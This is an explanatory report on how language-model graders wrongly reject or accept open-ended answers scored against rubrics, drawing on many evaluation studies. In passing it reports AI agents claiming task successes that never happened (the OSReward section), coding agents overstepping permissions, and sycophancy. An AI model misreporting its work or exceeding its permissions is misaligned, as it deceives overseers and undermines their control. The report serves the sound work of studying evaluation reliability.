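# False negatives in rubric-based model grading of open-ended tasks

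## What a false negative is when a model grades an open-ended answer

An open-ended task is a request with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a plan, a recommendation or advice. Developers of AI systems often score the answers with a second language model, called the grader (or, in many papers, the judge), which checks each answer against a written list of criteria, called the rubric. A false negative occurs when the grader rejects an answer that people accept, or decides that an answer fails a criterion when people agree that it meets it. This makes the system under test look worse than it is. A false positive, where the grader accepts what people reject, makes the system look better than it is.

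False negatives predate model graders. For years researchers scored question-answering systems by string matching, which counts an answer as correct only if its text equals or contains a reference answer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that "The capital is Madison" and "Madison" are different strings, although both may answer the question correctly. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports a manual check of several systems' answers, which found that exact matching had severely underestimated their accuracy, mostly because of variations in phrasing. It also found that a language model prompted to grade was a reasonable substitute for human evaluation. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found that on a sample of 400 trivia questions, exact matching agreed with people 26 percentage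 points less often than people agreed with each other. Developers turned to models both because string matching makes these errors and because human graders, who avoid them, are slow and expensive. A model can recognise a paraphrase, but it has more trouble with correct answers that share little with the reference. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example of a request to name three cities in Europe, which many entirely different lists satisfy. A model can also wrongly reject an answer that only implies the right content, because there is no paraphrase to recognise.

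### How verdicts become a score

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. It classifies rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric marks several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks quality into small yes-or-no propositions.

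The full procedure is easiest to see in a benchmark of 101 research requests, which Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *ResearchRubrics*. Experts wrote between 20 and 43 criteria for each request and gave each criterion a weight from −5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks something a valid answer cannot do without. A negative weight marks a penalty criterion, which describes a mistake and lowers the score when the answer commits it. The grader checks the answer against every criterion and returns a verdict *m* for each: 1 for satisfied, 0.5 for partially satisfied, 0 for not satisfied. The score is then

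$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where *w* is the weight. An answer that satisfies every positive criterion and commits none of the listed mistakes scores 1.

The score depends on details of this procedure. When Sharma and colleagues counted partially satisfied criteria as not satisfied, the best system's score fell from 67.7% to 61.5%, although its answers were the same. Designs also differ in what the grader sees. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) use weights from 1 to 3 to score changes to software, but withhold them from the grader so that they cannot bias its verdicts.

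### Four answers to one question

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of assistants' memory, includes a scenario in which a user tells an assistant about a daily ten-mile bike ride to the office. Later, the user complains that a leg cast has to stay on for at least six more weeks. The user now asks for the best way to get to a mandatory meeting at the office tomorrow morning. Here are four possible answers, with the verdict a reasonable person might give and a grader's verdicts under two different criteria.

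| Answer | A person | Criterion: "The answer mentions the leg cast" | Criterion: "The answer includes a way to travel that suits someone in a leg cast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Take a taxi, because of your cast | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| B: Take a taxi | Accepts | Rejects (false negative) | Accepts |
| C: Cycle | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| D: A list of every transport option | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts (false positive) |

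Answer B acts on the right fact without stating it. It gets the user to the meeting, as the user asked, but a grader whose only criterion is a mention of the cast has to reject it. That is a statement criterion, which an answer meets only by saying a particular thing. The criterion in the last column is a loose attempt at an outcome criterion, which an answer meets if the action it recommends fits the facts, whether or not it names them. This criterion correctly passes B, but it also passes D, because D lists every option, including a taxi. D should fail because it recommends nothing and its list also includes cycling.

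The person's verdict on B is disputable. An assistant could sensibly suggest a taxi to anyone with an important meeting, so B is weaker evidence than A that the assistant remembered the cast. A developer who cares only about memory might want to reject B. Calling a grade a false negative always assumes some human verdict as the reference, and people may give a different verdict on the same answer if they are asked a different question about it.

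Weighted scoring reduces the error but does not remove it. Suppose the rubric uses both criteria from the table, giving 3 points for mentioning the cast and 5 for a suitable way to travel, and subtracts 4 for recommending cycling. A scores 1, B scores 5/8 (about 0.63), and C scores −0.5. D also scores 0.63 if the grader does not treat listing an option as recommending it. B, a good answer, then ties with D, an unhelpful one, and both fail if the pass mark is 0.7.

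### The table of verdicts and the basic measures

Suppose that people and a grader each judge the same 100 answers. The figures are invented.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 48 (true positives) | 12 (false negatives) | 60 |
| People reject | 4 (false positives) | 36 (true negatives) | 40 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The usual measures all follow from these four cells.

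| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | Share of human-accepted answers that the grader rejects | 12/60 = 20% |
| Recall | Share of human-accepted answers that the grader accepts; one minus the false negative rate | 48/60 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of human-rejected answers that the grader accepts | 4/40 = 10% |
| Specificity | Share of human-rejected answers that the grader rejects; one minus the false positive rate | 36/40 = 90% |
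| Precision | Share of grader-accepted answers that people accept | 48/52 = 92% |
| Agreement | Share of all answers with the same verdict from both | 84/100 = 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement corrected for chance | 0.68 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. If people accept 60% of answers and the grader accepts 52%, the expected agreement by chance is 0.60 × 0.52 + 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.504. With an observed agreement of 0.84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.68. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

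Many papers report only agreement, kappa or F1, which combines precision and recall into one number (0.86 here). None of these measures distinguishes false negatives from false positives. If the grader made 4 false negatives and 12 false positives instead of 12 and 4, all three figures would stay the same. But the original grader passes 52 answers where people pass 60, while the second would pass 60 where people pass 52. To tell whether scores are too low or too high, readers need the false negative and false positive rates separately, or the four counts.

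Another weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common acceptable answers are. If the error rates stay at 20% and 10% but people accept 90 of the 100 answers instead of 60, agreement falls only from 84% to 81%, while kappa drops from 0.68 to 0.40. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their permissions, violations were so rare on some measures that a few disagreements pushed kappa to zero or below, despite high raw agreement. High raw agreement is not reliable on its own either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calculates that a grader with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, has a kappa of only about 0.48. Thakur and colleagues abandoned kappa because of its theoretical problems and used a related statistic, Scott's pi, which, like kappa, does not show the direction of the error.

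Papers differ in what they count as positive, so their rates may not be directly comparable. Above, the positive class is an acceptable answer. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* it is a violation, so a false negative there means that the grader was too lenient and missed a violation. Under that convention, recall in the example of 100 answers would be 90% instead of 80%, precision would be 75% instead of 92%, and the false negative and false positive rates would swap. Thakur and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. Their table of error types gives GPT-4 a "recall" of 33.9% on under-specified answers, which means that it caught about a third of these wrong answers and passed the rest. A reader who assumed the usual convention would conclude that GPT-4 was far too strict.

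The same problem arises with penalty criteria. Suppose a criterion deducts points for recommending cycling. If people find that an answer recommends cycling and the grader finds that it does not, the grader has missed a "met" criterion, and the answer's score goes up. The verdict on a penalty criterion therefore has to be reversed before it enters the table.

False negatives can be counted per criterion or per answer. A false negative on one criterion removes only that criterion's weight from a weighted score, but it fails the whole answer if every criterion is required. If ten criteria are required, each with a 5% false negative rate and independent errors, the grader would wrongly fail about 40% of answers that meet all ten.

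### Grading error and rubric error

Two different faults can lead a grader to reject answer B, and the verdict alone does not reveal which one is at work.

Suppose the criterion is that the recommended way to travel suits someone in a leg cast, and the grader marks it as unmet because B does not mention the cast. A person would mark it as met, because the criterion doesn't require a mention. This is a grading error, which occurs when the grader applies a criterion differently from how a person would. Now suppose the criterion is that the answer mentions the cast. The grader is right to mark it as unmet, but a careful person who would do the same may well say that B is a good answer overall. This is a rubric error, which occurs when the grader applies the criterion as written but the criterion rules out an answer that people find acceptable as a whole.

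Researchers distinguish rubric errors from grader errors under several names. Chen and colleagues ask separately whether rubrics are well constructed and whether graders apply them faithfully. Gerek and colleagues use "item-sampling error" for criteria that depart from what the task requires, for example when only one particular implementation can satisfy a criterion, and "rating error" for a grader's wrong verdict on a criterion. They instructed the model that wrote their rubrics to avoid criteria that only one implementation could satisfy, but among software changes that passed the tests, those resembling the reference solution still scored higher than those that did not. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) classes such criteria as "Misaligned or Rigid", a category that covers requirements so narrow that they predictably penalise good answers.

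To find grading error, people must judge the same answer against the same criterion as the grader. *Rubricon* (2026) does this for more than 3,400 pairs of an answer and an expert-written criterion, to measure the grader's errors separately from the rubric's quality. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison and also examines the graders' mistakes. One recurring pattern is what the paper calls "requirement expansion", in which the grader adds conditions, such as specific wording or extra reasoning, that the criterion does not contain. In one case, an answer described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code. People marked the criterion as met, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked it as unmet because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation measure. Answer B is the same kind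 of case. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) likewise found three model graders stricter than experts on the same rubric items for research plans, and suggests that they interpret partial fulfilment differently.

Such studies cannot detect rubric error, because the people in them are bound by the same rubric. Detecting it requires people to judge the whole answer without the rubric. *JudgmentBench* (2026) comes close to this. Practising attorneys scored answers to 30 legal tasks against rubrics, and attorneys from the same pool also said which of two answers they preferred. A language model had written the answers at three intended levels of quality. The preferences recovered the intended order well, with a mean rank correlation of 0.908 (1 is the same order, 0 is no relation), while the rubric scores barely recovered it, at 0.150. People applied the rubrics, so errors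 by a model grader cannot explain the gap. Rubric error may not explain all of it either, because choosing between two answers may be easier than scoring one, and the "correct" order was the one the researchers had built in.

To separate the two errors fully, a study needs three verdicts on each answer: the grader's with the rubric, a person's with the rubric, and a person's without it. Differences between the first two are grading error, and differences between the last two are rubric error. A study that only compares the grader with people judging without the rubric measures both errors combined, and they can cancel out. For example, if the criterion calls for a mention of the cast and a lenient grader passes B anyway, the pass is a false positive under the criterion even though it matches people's overall judgement.

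The boundary is also unclear when a criterion is vague. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who wants a new column on one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the others. If an attempt restyles another sheet, both people and models may disagree about whether it breaks the criterion "no other sheet is modified". Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their source criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Two independent groups of people still disagreed on about one verdict in ten for the clear criteria that remained, before a further check settled the final labels.

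## Studies in which the grader rejects answers people accept

The most detailed evidence of grading error on open-ended tasks comes from two benchmarks of assistants' memory. In both, people checked a sample of the grader's verdicts against the rubric the grader had used, and nearly all the errors they found lowered the tested system's score.

### Questions about a user's changed circumstances

The leg-cast scenario comes from STALE, which Chao and colleagues built from 400 such cases. In each one a user mentions a fact in a long chat history, and a later remark makes that fact out of date without correcting it. The history is about 150,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and most of it is unrelated conversation. Each case comes with three questions:

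- A direct question asks about the old fact, for example whether the user still cycles to the office.
- A false-premise question takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a new scenic cycling route to work. The assistant passes if it notices the problem.
- A planning or recommendation question mentions neither fact, but a good answer depends on the new one. The request for the best way to get to the meeting is of this type.

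The grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, receives the old and new facts, a note on why the new one overrides the old, the three questions and the three answers. It has no reference answer, and it returns all three verdicts in one reply. It judges answers to planning questions by outcome, requiring the recommendation to suit the user's new situation.

Chao and colleagues labelled 240 answers by hand, 80 of each type, using the grader's rubric. Half the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and half from GPT-5.4. Some of the counts below were calculated for this report from the paper's percentages.

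| Question type | People accept | Of these, grader rejects | People reject | Of these, grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 51 | 0 | 29 | 1 (3%) |
| False premise | 14 | 1 (7%) | 66 | 1 (2%) |
| Planning or recommendation | 42 | 7 (17%) | 38 | 0 |
| All | 107 | 8 (7%) | 133 | 2 (2%) |

The overall agreement of 95.8% and kappa of 0.92 obscure a problem with planning questions, where the grader rejected one in six acceptable answers. This concentration is unlikely to be due to chance. If the eight wrong rejections had fallen at random among the 107 accepted answers, seven or more would have landed on planning questions only about 0.6% of the time (own calculation). The exact rejection rate for planning questions is much less certain, because with 42 accepted answers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 31%. Finding no false positives among 38 rejected answers is also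 compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 9%.

Chao and colleagues suggest that a planning answer can be acceptable without explicitly stating the user's new situation, such as one that only recommends a taxi. If so, rejecting such answers is the "requirement expansion" that Peng and colleagues describe. But Chao and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, and they do not report how many of the seven rejected answers left the new fact unmentioned or whether mentioning it would have changed the verdicts. Another possible explanation is that the rubric also tells the grader to fail vague answers, and people may have a different standard for vagueness. The grader also judges three answers at once, so a bad answer to one question might affect its verdict on another.

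When the new fact affected the old one only indirectly, as a broken leg affects cycling, the grader wrongly rejected 5 of the 48 answers that people accepted. When both facts concerned the same thing, such as the user's home city, it wrongly rejected 3 of 59. It also had a higher false negative rate on GPT-5.4's answers than on Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so the error may not affect all systems equally. Both comparisons are only suggestive because the numbers are small.

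### Requests in group chats

*One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger check that separates the errors by type of criterion. Its benchmark, GroupAssistBench, draws on 50 real Chinese-language group chats that included an AI assistant. It contains 1,021 open-ended requests, such as drafting a plan or a summary for the group. In one chat, nine people planning a trip moved their departure from May 1 to April 30, and someone later asked the assistant to post a reminder about tickets and costs. The rubric for that request gives points for counting all nine travellers and remembering that one of them wants a window seat, and deducts points for using the old date.

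The rubrics contain three types of criteria. Criteria on remembered facts are worth 2 or 3 points and are statement criteria, because the reply must explicitly reflect the fact. Service criteria are worth 1 or 2 points and cover what the request calls for, such as a concise format. Penalty criteria deduct 1 to 3 points for mistakes in using memory. The researchers based them on 97 complaints that chat members made about the assistant's replies.

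Three annotators checked the grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, by marking every criterion as met or not met for three systems' replies to 60 requests, without seeing the grader's verdicts. Each annotator gave 1,152 verdicts, and the majority verdict served as the reference. The counts in the last two columns are our own calculations from the published percentages.

| Criterion type | Verdicts | Precision | Recall | Met according to people only | Met according to the grader only |
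|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered fact | 351 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 50 | 0 |
| Service, required | 300 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 32 | 1 |
| Service, optional | 180 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 21 | 4 |
| Penalty | 321 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0 | 15 |

The grader never credited a remembered fact that the majority found missing, but it often failed to credit one that the majority found present. Hu and colleagues report these misses as 14.2% of all 351 verdicts, including the 200 or so where people agreed that the reply did not meet the criterion. The grader missed about a third of the roughly 150 criteria that people marked as met.

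The choice of denominator affects one of the paper's findings. The researchers estimate how often a system fails to use an available memory, and say that allowing for the grader's misses would reduce this share by roughly a seventh. In the checked sample, however, about 50 of the grader's 250 "not met" verdicts on remembered facts were wrong, which suggests a reduction closer to a fifth (own calculation).

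According to Hu and colleagues, the grader typically missed a fact when the reply paraphrased it instead of using the rubric's wording. They give no count. This differs from the failure Chao and colleagues suspect, because here the reply does contain the fact.

The grader also applied penalties too readily. It reported 29 mistakes and overlooked none, but the majority confirmed only 14 of the 29. About 118 of the 123 disagreements between the grader and the majority lowered the score, through either a wrongly applied penalty or missed credit (own calculation).

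As a result, the grader's mean score was 0.13 below the one computed from the human verdicts. On this benchmark, that is about the gap between the first and seventh of the 14 configurations tested (0.469 and 0.344). Yet the grader agreed with the majority on 89.3% of verdicts, while the annotators agreed with each other on 89.8%. A grader can therefore agree with people about as often as they agree with one another and still be clearly biased, if nearly all its disagreements lower the score, as they did here.

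The grader and every annotator ranked the three systems in the same order. However, the systems' scores on the full benchmark are far apart (0.431, 0.362 and 0.247), so this does not show that the grader can rank close competitors, such as GPT-5.6 Terra at 0.431 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.428. The bias may also vary between systems. One of the three, the memory system EverMemOS, declined to answer 25 of the 60 requests, and on those replies the grader and the majority agreed on 95–100% of criteria. A refusal contains little that a strict grader could fail to credit, so strictness probably lowers scores more for systems that attempt an answer.

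People also differ in strictness. When the team first checked whether the benchmark's items were valid, one annotator rejected 24% of them, while the three whose work the paper uses rejected 5–10%. The team decided that this annotator had read the guidelines too strictly, so it clarified the guidelines and excluded the annotator's labels. If someone equally strict had judged the replies, the grader might have looked less severe.

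### Smaller checks with the same result

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, asked models for advice on everyday situations in 75 countries, such as what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped present. Two graders, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, labelled each answer as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with a documented local norm, in this case that people do not open gifts immediately. Three annotators, given the same information, labelled 65 of the answers, producing 105 labels. They chose "aligned" 59.0% of the time, while the graders chose it 48.6% and 49.5% of the time. Gemma was stricter in 86.7% of its disagreements with the annotators, and Qwen in 85.7%.

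These figures imply false negative rates of 21% and 19%, and false positive rates of about 5% (own calculation). The sample has fewer than 105 distinct answers, because 60 of the 105 labels come from 20 answers that all three annotators labelled. Each grader matched the majority label on 90% of those 20 answers.

An audit of a sycophancy benchmark, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026), provides more limited evidence. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, grade answers to mathematics problems and medical questions, and four annotators labelled 48 of them. They excluded 10 answers cut off by a length limit and 3 on which the annotators split evenly, then compared the grader with the majority label on the remaining 35. The two disagreed on six, and in almost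 all of those the grader marked an answer incorrect that people called correct. Six disagreements are too few to give a useful rate. The grader was also judging correctness, which differs from judging the quality of a plan.

Graders also err toward rejection on tasks that have a reference answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, two of the authors rated GPT-4o's answers using the official answers and relevant legal documents. The grader wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, which is 15% of the answers people accepted and 3% of those they rejected (own calculation). The paper gives the example of an answer that is consistent with the facts but leaves out detail, which a person would pass and the grader might not. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), on questions about databases, found 8 false negatives and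 1 false positive in one check. In a second check, people would have accepted 7 of 15 items that the grader had rejected. Excess false negatives therefore occur outside plans and advice too, although within STALE the open-ended questions fared worst.

### Conservative scores and exaggerated gaps

Chao et al., Hu et al. and Arif et al. all describe their automatic scores as conservative. That is reasonable for a single score, since the true value is probably higher. But when open-ended answers are compared with answers to simpler questions, a grader that is too strict only with the open-ended ones makes the gap look larger than it is.

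One of the main findings from STALE is that models often recognise that a fact is out of date when asked directly, but fail to act on this in a plan. When the old and new facts concerned the same thing, Qwen3.5-27B scored 76% on direct questions and 39% on planning questions. In the human check, the grader rejected no acceptable answers to direct questions but about one in six acceptable answers to planning questions, so these errors explain part of the difference. Correcting for them would raise the planning score only to about 47%, so most of the difference would remain.

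False negatives could affect the cultural study's conclusion more. Arif and colleagues found that models choose the documented behaviour more often in a two-option question than they recommend it in free advice, and they conclude that multiple-choice tests overstate how well models behave. Told only the country, Qwen-3.5-27B scored 87.3% with two options and 74.5% in free advice. Only the free advice needs a model grader, so false negatives would widen this gap. In the human check, people labelled answers "aligned" about 10 points more often than the graders did. Raising the free-advice scores by that much would remove most of Qwen's 12.8-point gap and about half of Gemma-3-12B's 20.5-point gap. This estimate is rough because the checked answers came from several models and prompt versions.

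Gupta and colleagues argue that the bias largely cancels out in their results, because each result compares two versions of a prompt and the grader's errors were about equally common in both. This reasoning does not apply to a comparison between multiple choice and free advice.

### Comparisons with experts' overall judgement

In the main checks above, people judged answers against the same rubric, norm or reference as the grader, so the checks mostly don't test whether those standards are themselves wrong. For example, one norm in the cultural study is that people in Hungary are expected to spend much of their free time with family. When asked how someone there should spend a free weekend, Gemma-3-12B suggested thermal baths, museums and walks, and the graders marked the answer only partially aligned. Many people would find this advice acceptable, but annotators who have to judge it against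 the norm cannot record that opinion.

Hu and colleagues examined their rubrics as well as their grader. They asked annotators whether a reply that satisfied the rubric would be a good reply, and the majority said yes for 96.7% of 60 rubrics. They did not ask whether a good reply could fail the rubric. The annotators also confirmed, for 97.5% of 120 items, that a good reply needed the remembered facts. But a reply can depend on a fact without stating it, as the taxi recommendation does.

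None of the studies below compares rubric scores on open-ended tasks with experts' decisions to accept or reject whole answers, though several make similar comparisons.

*MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B as a grader on 29,511 judgements from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, each labelled by two to five physicians. The grader scored 0.698 on a version of F1, slightly above the 0.672 physicians scored against one another. But the physicians labelled whether an answer met a particular criterion, so their labels do not show whether they would have accepted the answer as a whole.

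A successor, HealthBench Professional, also grades physicians' own answers. According to the abstract reproduced by Wizwand, three or more physicians wrote and revised the rubrics, and physicians with the relevant specialty answered every task with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored the physicians. Tokenfeed's *AI beats doctors at their own jobs* gives scores of 59.0 for the model and 43.7 for the physicians, but it is a weak source for exact figures.

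The specialists' answers may have scored low because the rubrics reward content that a competent physician would reasonably leave out, because the physicians overlooked things that matter, or because the grader failed to credit what they wrote. The tasks are also not typical, since OpenAI selected them partly for being difficult for its own models. To choose between these explanations, other physicians would have to read the answers without the rubric and say whether they would accept them.

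Graded expert answers are most informative when the experts have not seen the rubric. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), a benchmark of planning in physical settings, ten experts answered 1,200 items. Half of the items were multiple choice, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers to the rest with the same rubrics it used for models. The experts came from the pool that helped develop the tasks and rubrics, so they had a good idea of what would earn points. Such a test would tend to understate rubric error, and the paper warns against reading the result as an independent human ceiling. *MA-Bench* (2026), which grades operational planning briefs, includes no human-written briefs, so it does not show what score a good professional's plan would get. Its expert planners agreed with one another only moderately on whether a brief met a rubric item (mean kappa 0.43), even though they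 had the rubric.

Other researchers compare rubric verdicts with people's preferences between two answers. In *RubricBench* (2026), agreement with human preferences rose by 27 points, to about 85%, when human-written rubrics replaced ones the grading models had written. The same model applied both sets, so the improvement came from the rubrics, and bad rubrics were a much bigger problem than bad grading. The remaining 15% disagreement could come from flaws in the human rubrics, mistakes in applying them, or doubtful preference labels. In *JudgmentBench*, which used attorneys and only 30 tasks, the gap between rubric scores and preferences was much wider. Both studies measure preference, however, and someone who prefers one answer may still accept the other.

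Experts who review rubrics find faults in them. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compares generated and expert-written rubrics for financial research questions, and found an error in the expert rubric for 3 of 45 questions. One participating analyst noted that expert rubrics often set no tolerance for small numerical differences. Such a rubric can reject a figure that an analyst would consider close enough. The same analyst also objected that expert rubrics give no credit for a later step whose only fault is that it relies on an earlier wrong figure.

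An acceptable answer can also lose points under a rubric whose criteria nobody disputes. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, independent experts reviewed the finished rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the judgements about their validity. But the rubrics are designed to include some criteria that an answer doesn't have to meet to be acceptable, though meeting them would improve it. An answer that misses several of these criteria scores lower, but a client may still be able to use it, so a pass mark set too high would make it a false negative.

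Graders usually cannot correct mistakes in a rubric. *FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level science problems, instructs the grader to follow the rubric even if it judges the answer correct and the rubric wrong. This stops the grader from inventing its own standards, but every mistake in the rubric then affects the score. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, recommends treating the expert's answer sheet as a reference and not as the only right answer. Researchers would then check why an answer differs from the sheet before counting the difference as an error.

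## Studies in which the grader accepts answers people reject

On some tasks, model graders accept most of the answers that people reject. The same model can be strict on one task and lenient or balanced on another.

### Feedback on students' programs

The most lenient graders appear in a study of programming feedback. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. The task is open-ended because many comments could help a student fix the same program. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models.

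Most graders accepted more than 96% of the feedback that experts called valid, but also more than 75% of the feedback that experts called invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but wrongly rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 graders. The graders were models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

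Overall accuracy hides the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A grader that accepts 96% of valid and 75% of invalid feedback would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a grader that accepts everything (own calculation). The first grader also understates the differences between systems. If a share *g* of a system's feedback is valid, it accepts 0.96*g* + 0.75(1 − *g*) = 0.75 + 0.21*g* of that feedback, so a system that gives valid feedback 10 percentage points more often scores only about 2 points higher.

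Jain and colleagues tried two ways to correct the estimated share of valid feedback. The simpler is a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least 4 of the 14 graders call it invalid. Across the six labelled systems, the worst estimate from a single grader was off by 17.6 points. A majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points, partly because 9.7% of the graders' verdicts were missing or unreadable and counted against the feedback. Repairing most of these verdicts cut the majority vote's largest error to 4.8 points, compared with 2.8 points for the veto.

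The veto estimates a score much better than it judges individual answers. It still accepts 69% of invalid feedback and rejects 4.5% of valid feedback. With the study's mix of valid and invalid feedback, 100 pieces would produce about 5 wrong acceptances and 4 wrong rejections, which nearly cancel out in the score. If 30% of the feedback were invalid, there would be about 21 wrong acceptances and 3 wrong rejections, and the score would be far too high (own calculation).

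The other correction is a regression that estimates each grader's error rates and each system's true share of valid feedback together. It assumes that

$$P_{ij} = g_i v_j^{+} + (1-g_i)(1-v_j^{-})$$

where *P* is the share of system *i*'s feedback that grader *j* accepts, *g* is the share that is really valid, *v*⁺ is the grader's recall and *v*⁻ its specificity. With 14 systems and 14 graders, there are 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns. Many sets of error rates fit the observed shares about equally well, so the method also needs human labels for some systems. It penalises estimates that depart from those labels, most heavily for specificity.

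With no labelled systems, the largest error was 15.8 points. With one, the regression matched the veto, and with five, the largest error fell to 1.2 points. The last figure makes the method look better than it is, because only one labelled system was left for testing, so 1.2 is a single error rather than the largest of several. The method also assumes that a grader has the same error rates for every system, and it corrects the total without identifying which verdicts are wrong.

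The prompt may have made the grader lenient. It described the feedback as a teaching assistant's and included a corrected program from the same model that wrote the feedback. It also included a warning that the feedback might be invalid, but the verdict in its worked example was "valid". Jain and colleagues did not test whether any of this affected the grader's verdicts.

### Computer tasks

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 graders on 1,019 runs in which AI agents carried out tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Each grader read the agent's written thoughts and actions, looked at the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Three people also judged every run, and senior reviewers settled their disagreements. In the final labels, 43% of runs were successes.

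Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all graders, and by about two to one among the strongest. In two-thirds of all errors, the grader accepted an unfinished task. Part of the imbalance arises because the set contains more failed runs than successful ones. After adjustment for this, graders were still about 2.3 times as likely to misjudge a failed run as a successful one, and the strongest graders about 1.5 times as likely (own calculation).

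The average hides large differences between models:

| Grader | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.2% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 13.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.1% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 7.8% |

All the graders had the same prompt, runs and human labels, so the differences come from the models. GPT-5.2 rejected more than a quarter of the successful runs on a task where most graders are too lenient.

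Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to graders' reliance on the agent's own account, in which the agent may claim a success that never happened. The prompt warned graders about this. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the screenshots changed only 5–7%, no more than rerunning a grader with some randomness. The text clearly has a large influence on verdicts, but the experiment doesn't establish that it causes the leniency. Removing it made graders less accurate, by 7.2 points on average, and the paper does not report whether they then accepted fewer failed runs.

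Graders also accept more failures when the failures are more convincing. The researchers assembled a harder set of 284 runs, mostly ones their annotators had disagreed on. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 50% of the failures in this set, compared with 18% in the full set, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 30% of those in the harder set.

Training can change which kind of error a grader tends to make. Before Sun and colleagues trained it as a grader, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 40% of failed runs and rejected 1% of successful ones. They trained it on about 97,000 examples of other models' judgements, and then on a smaller set, mostly of failures that looked like successes. The resulting grader accepted 14% of failures and rejected 13% of successes. The second stage barely changed the number of errors, but shifted them from wrong acceptances towards wrong rejections.

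### Military planning briefs

The task in *MA-Bench* is closer to planning and advice. A model reads ten to twelve documents about a fictional military crisis and writes a planning brief. The grader, GPT-5.6, checks the brief against expert-written criteria, many of which require a specific statement, such as naming the governments that have offered help. The grader receives the correct fact for each criterion but not the original documents.

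Four military planners, given the same information as the grader, judged 190 pairs of a brief and a criterion. They split evenly on 26, leaving 164 with a majority verdict. The planners failed 66% of these and the grader failed 57%, so the grader looks lenient. However, nearly all of the gap comes from penalty criteria, where *MA-Bench* uses "fail" to mean that the brief avoided the mistake. The published percentages imply these counts (own calculation):

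| Criteria | Verdicts | Planners fail | Grader fails | Only planners fail | Only grader fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 73 (60%) | 71 (58%) | 12 | 10 |
| Penalty | 42 | 35 (83%) | 23 (55%) | 13 | 1 |

On ordinary criteria, the grader was about as likely to be too strict as too lenient. It failed 20% of what the planners passed and passed 16% of what they failed. On penalty criteria, it reported 19 mistakes, while a majority of the planners reported 7. Taken at face value, the penalty counts suggest that the grader was too harsh, like the one Hu and colleagues used.

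The penalty figures are unreliable. Agreement between the grader and the planners was lowest on these criteria, with a kappa of 0.37 for lesser mistakes and 0.21 for critical ones, and the planners also agreed less with one another. In their notes, the planners blamed the reversed meaning of "pass" and "fail". Thirteen penalty criteria were also worded backwards, and the researchers corrected them only after the planners had finished.

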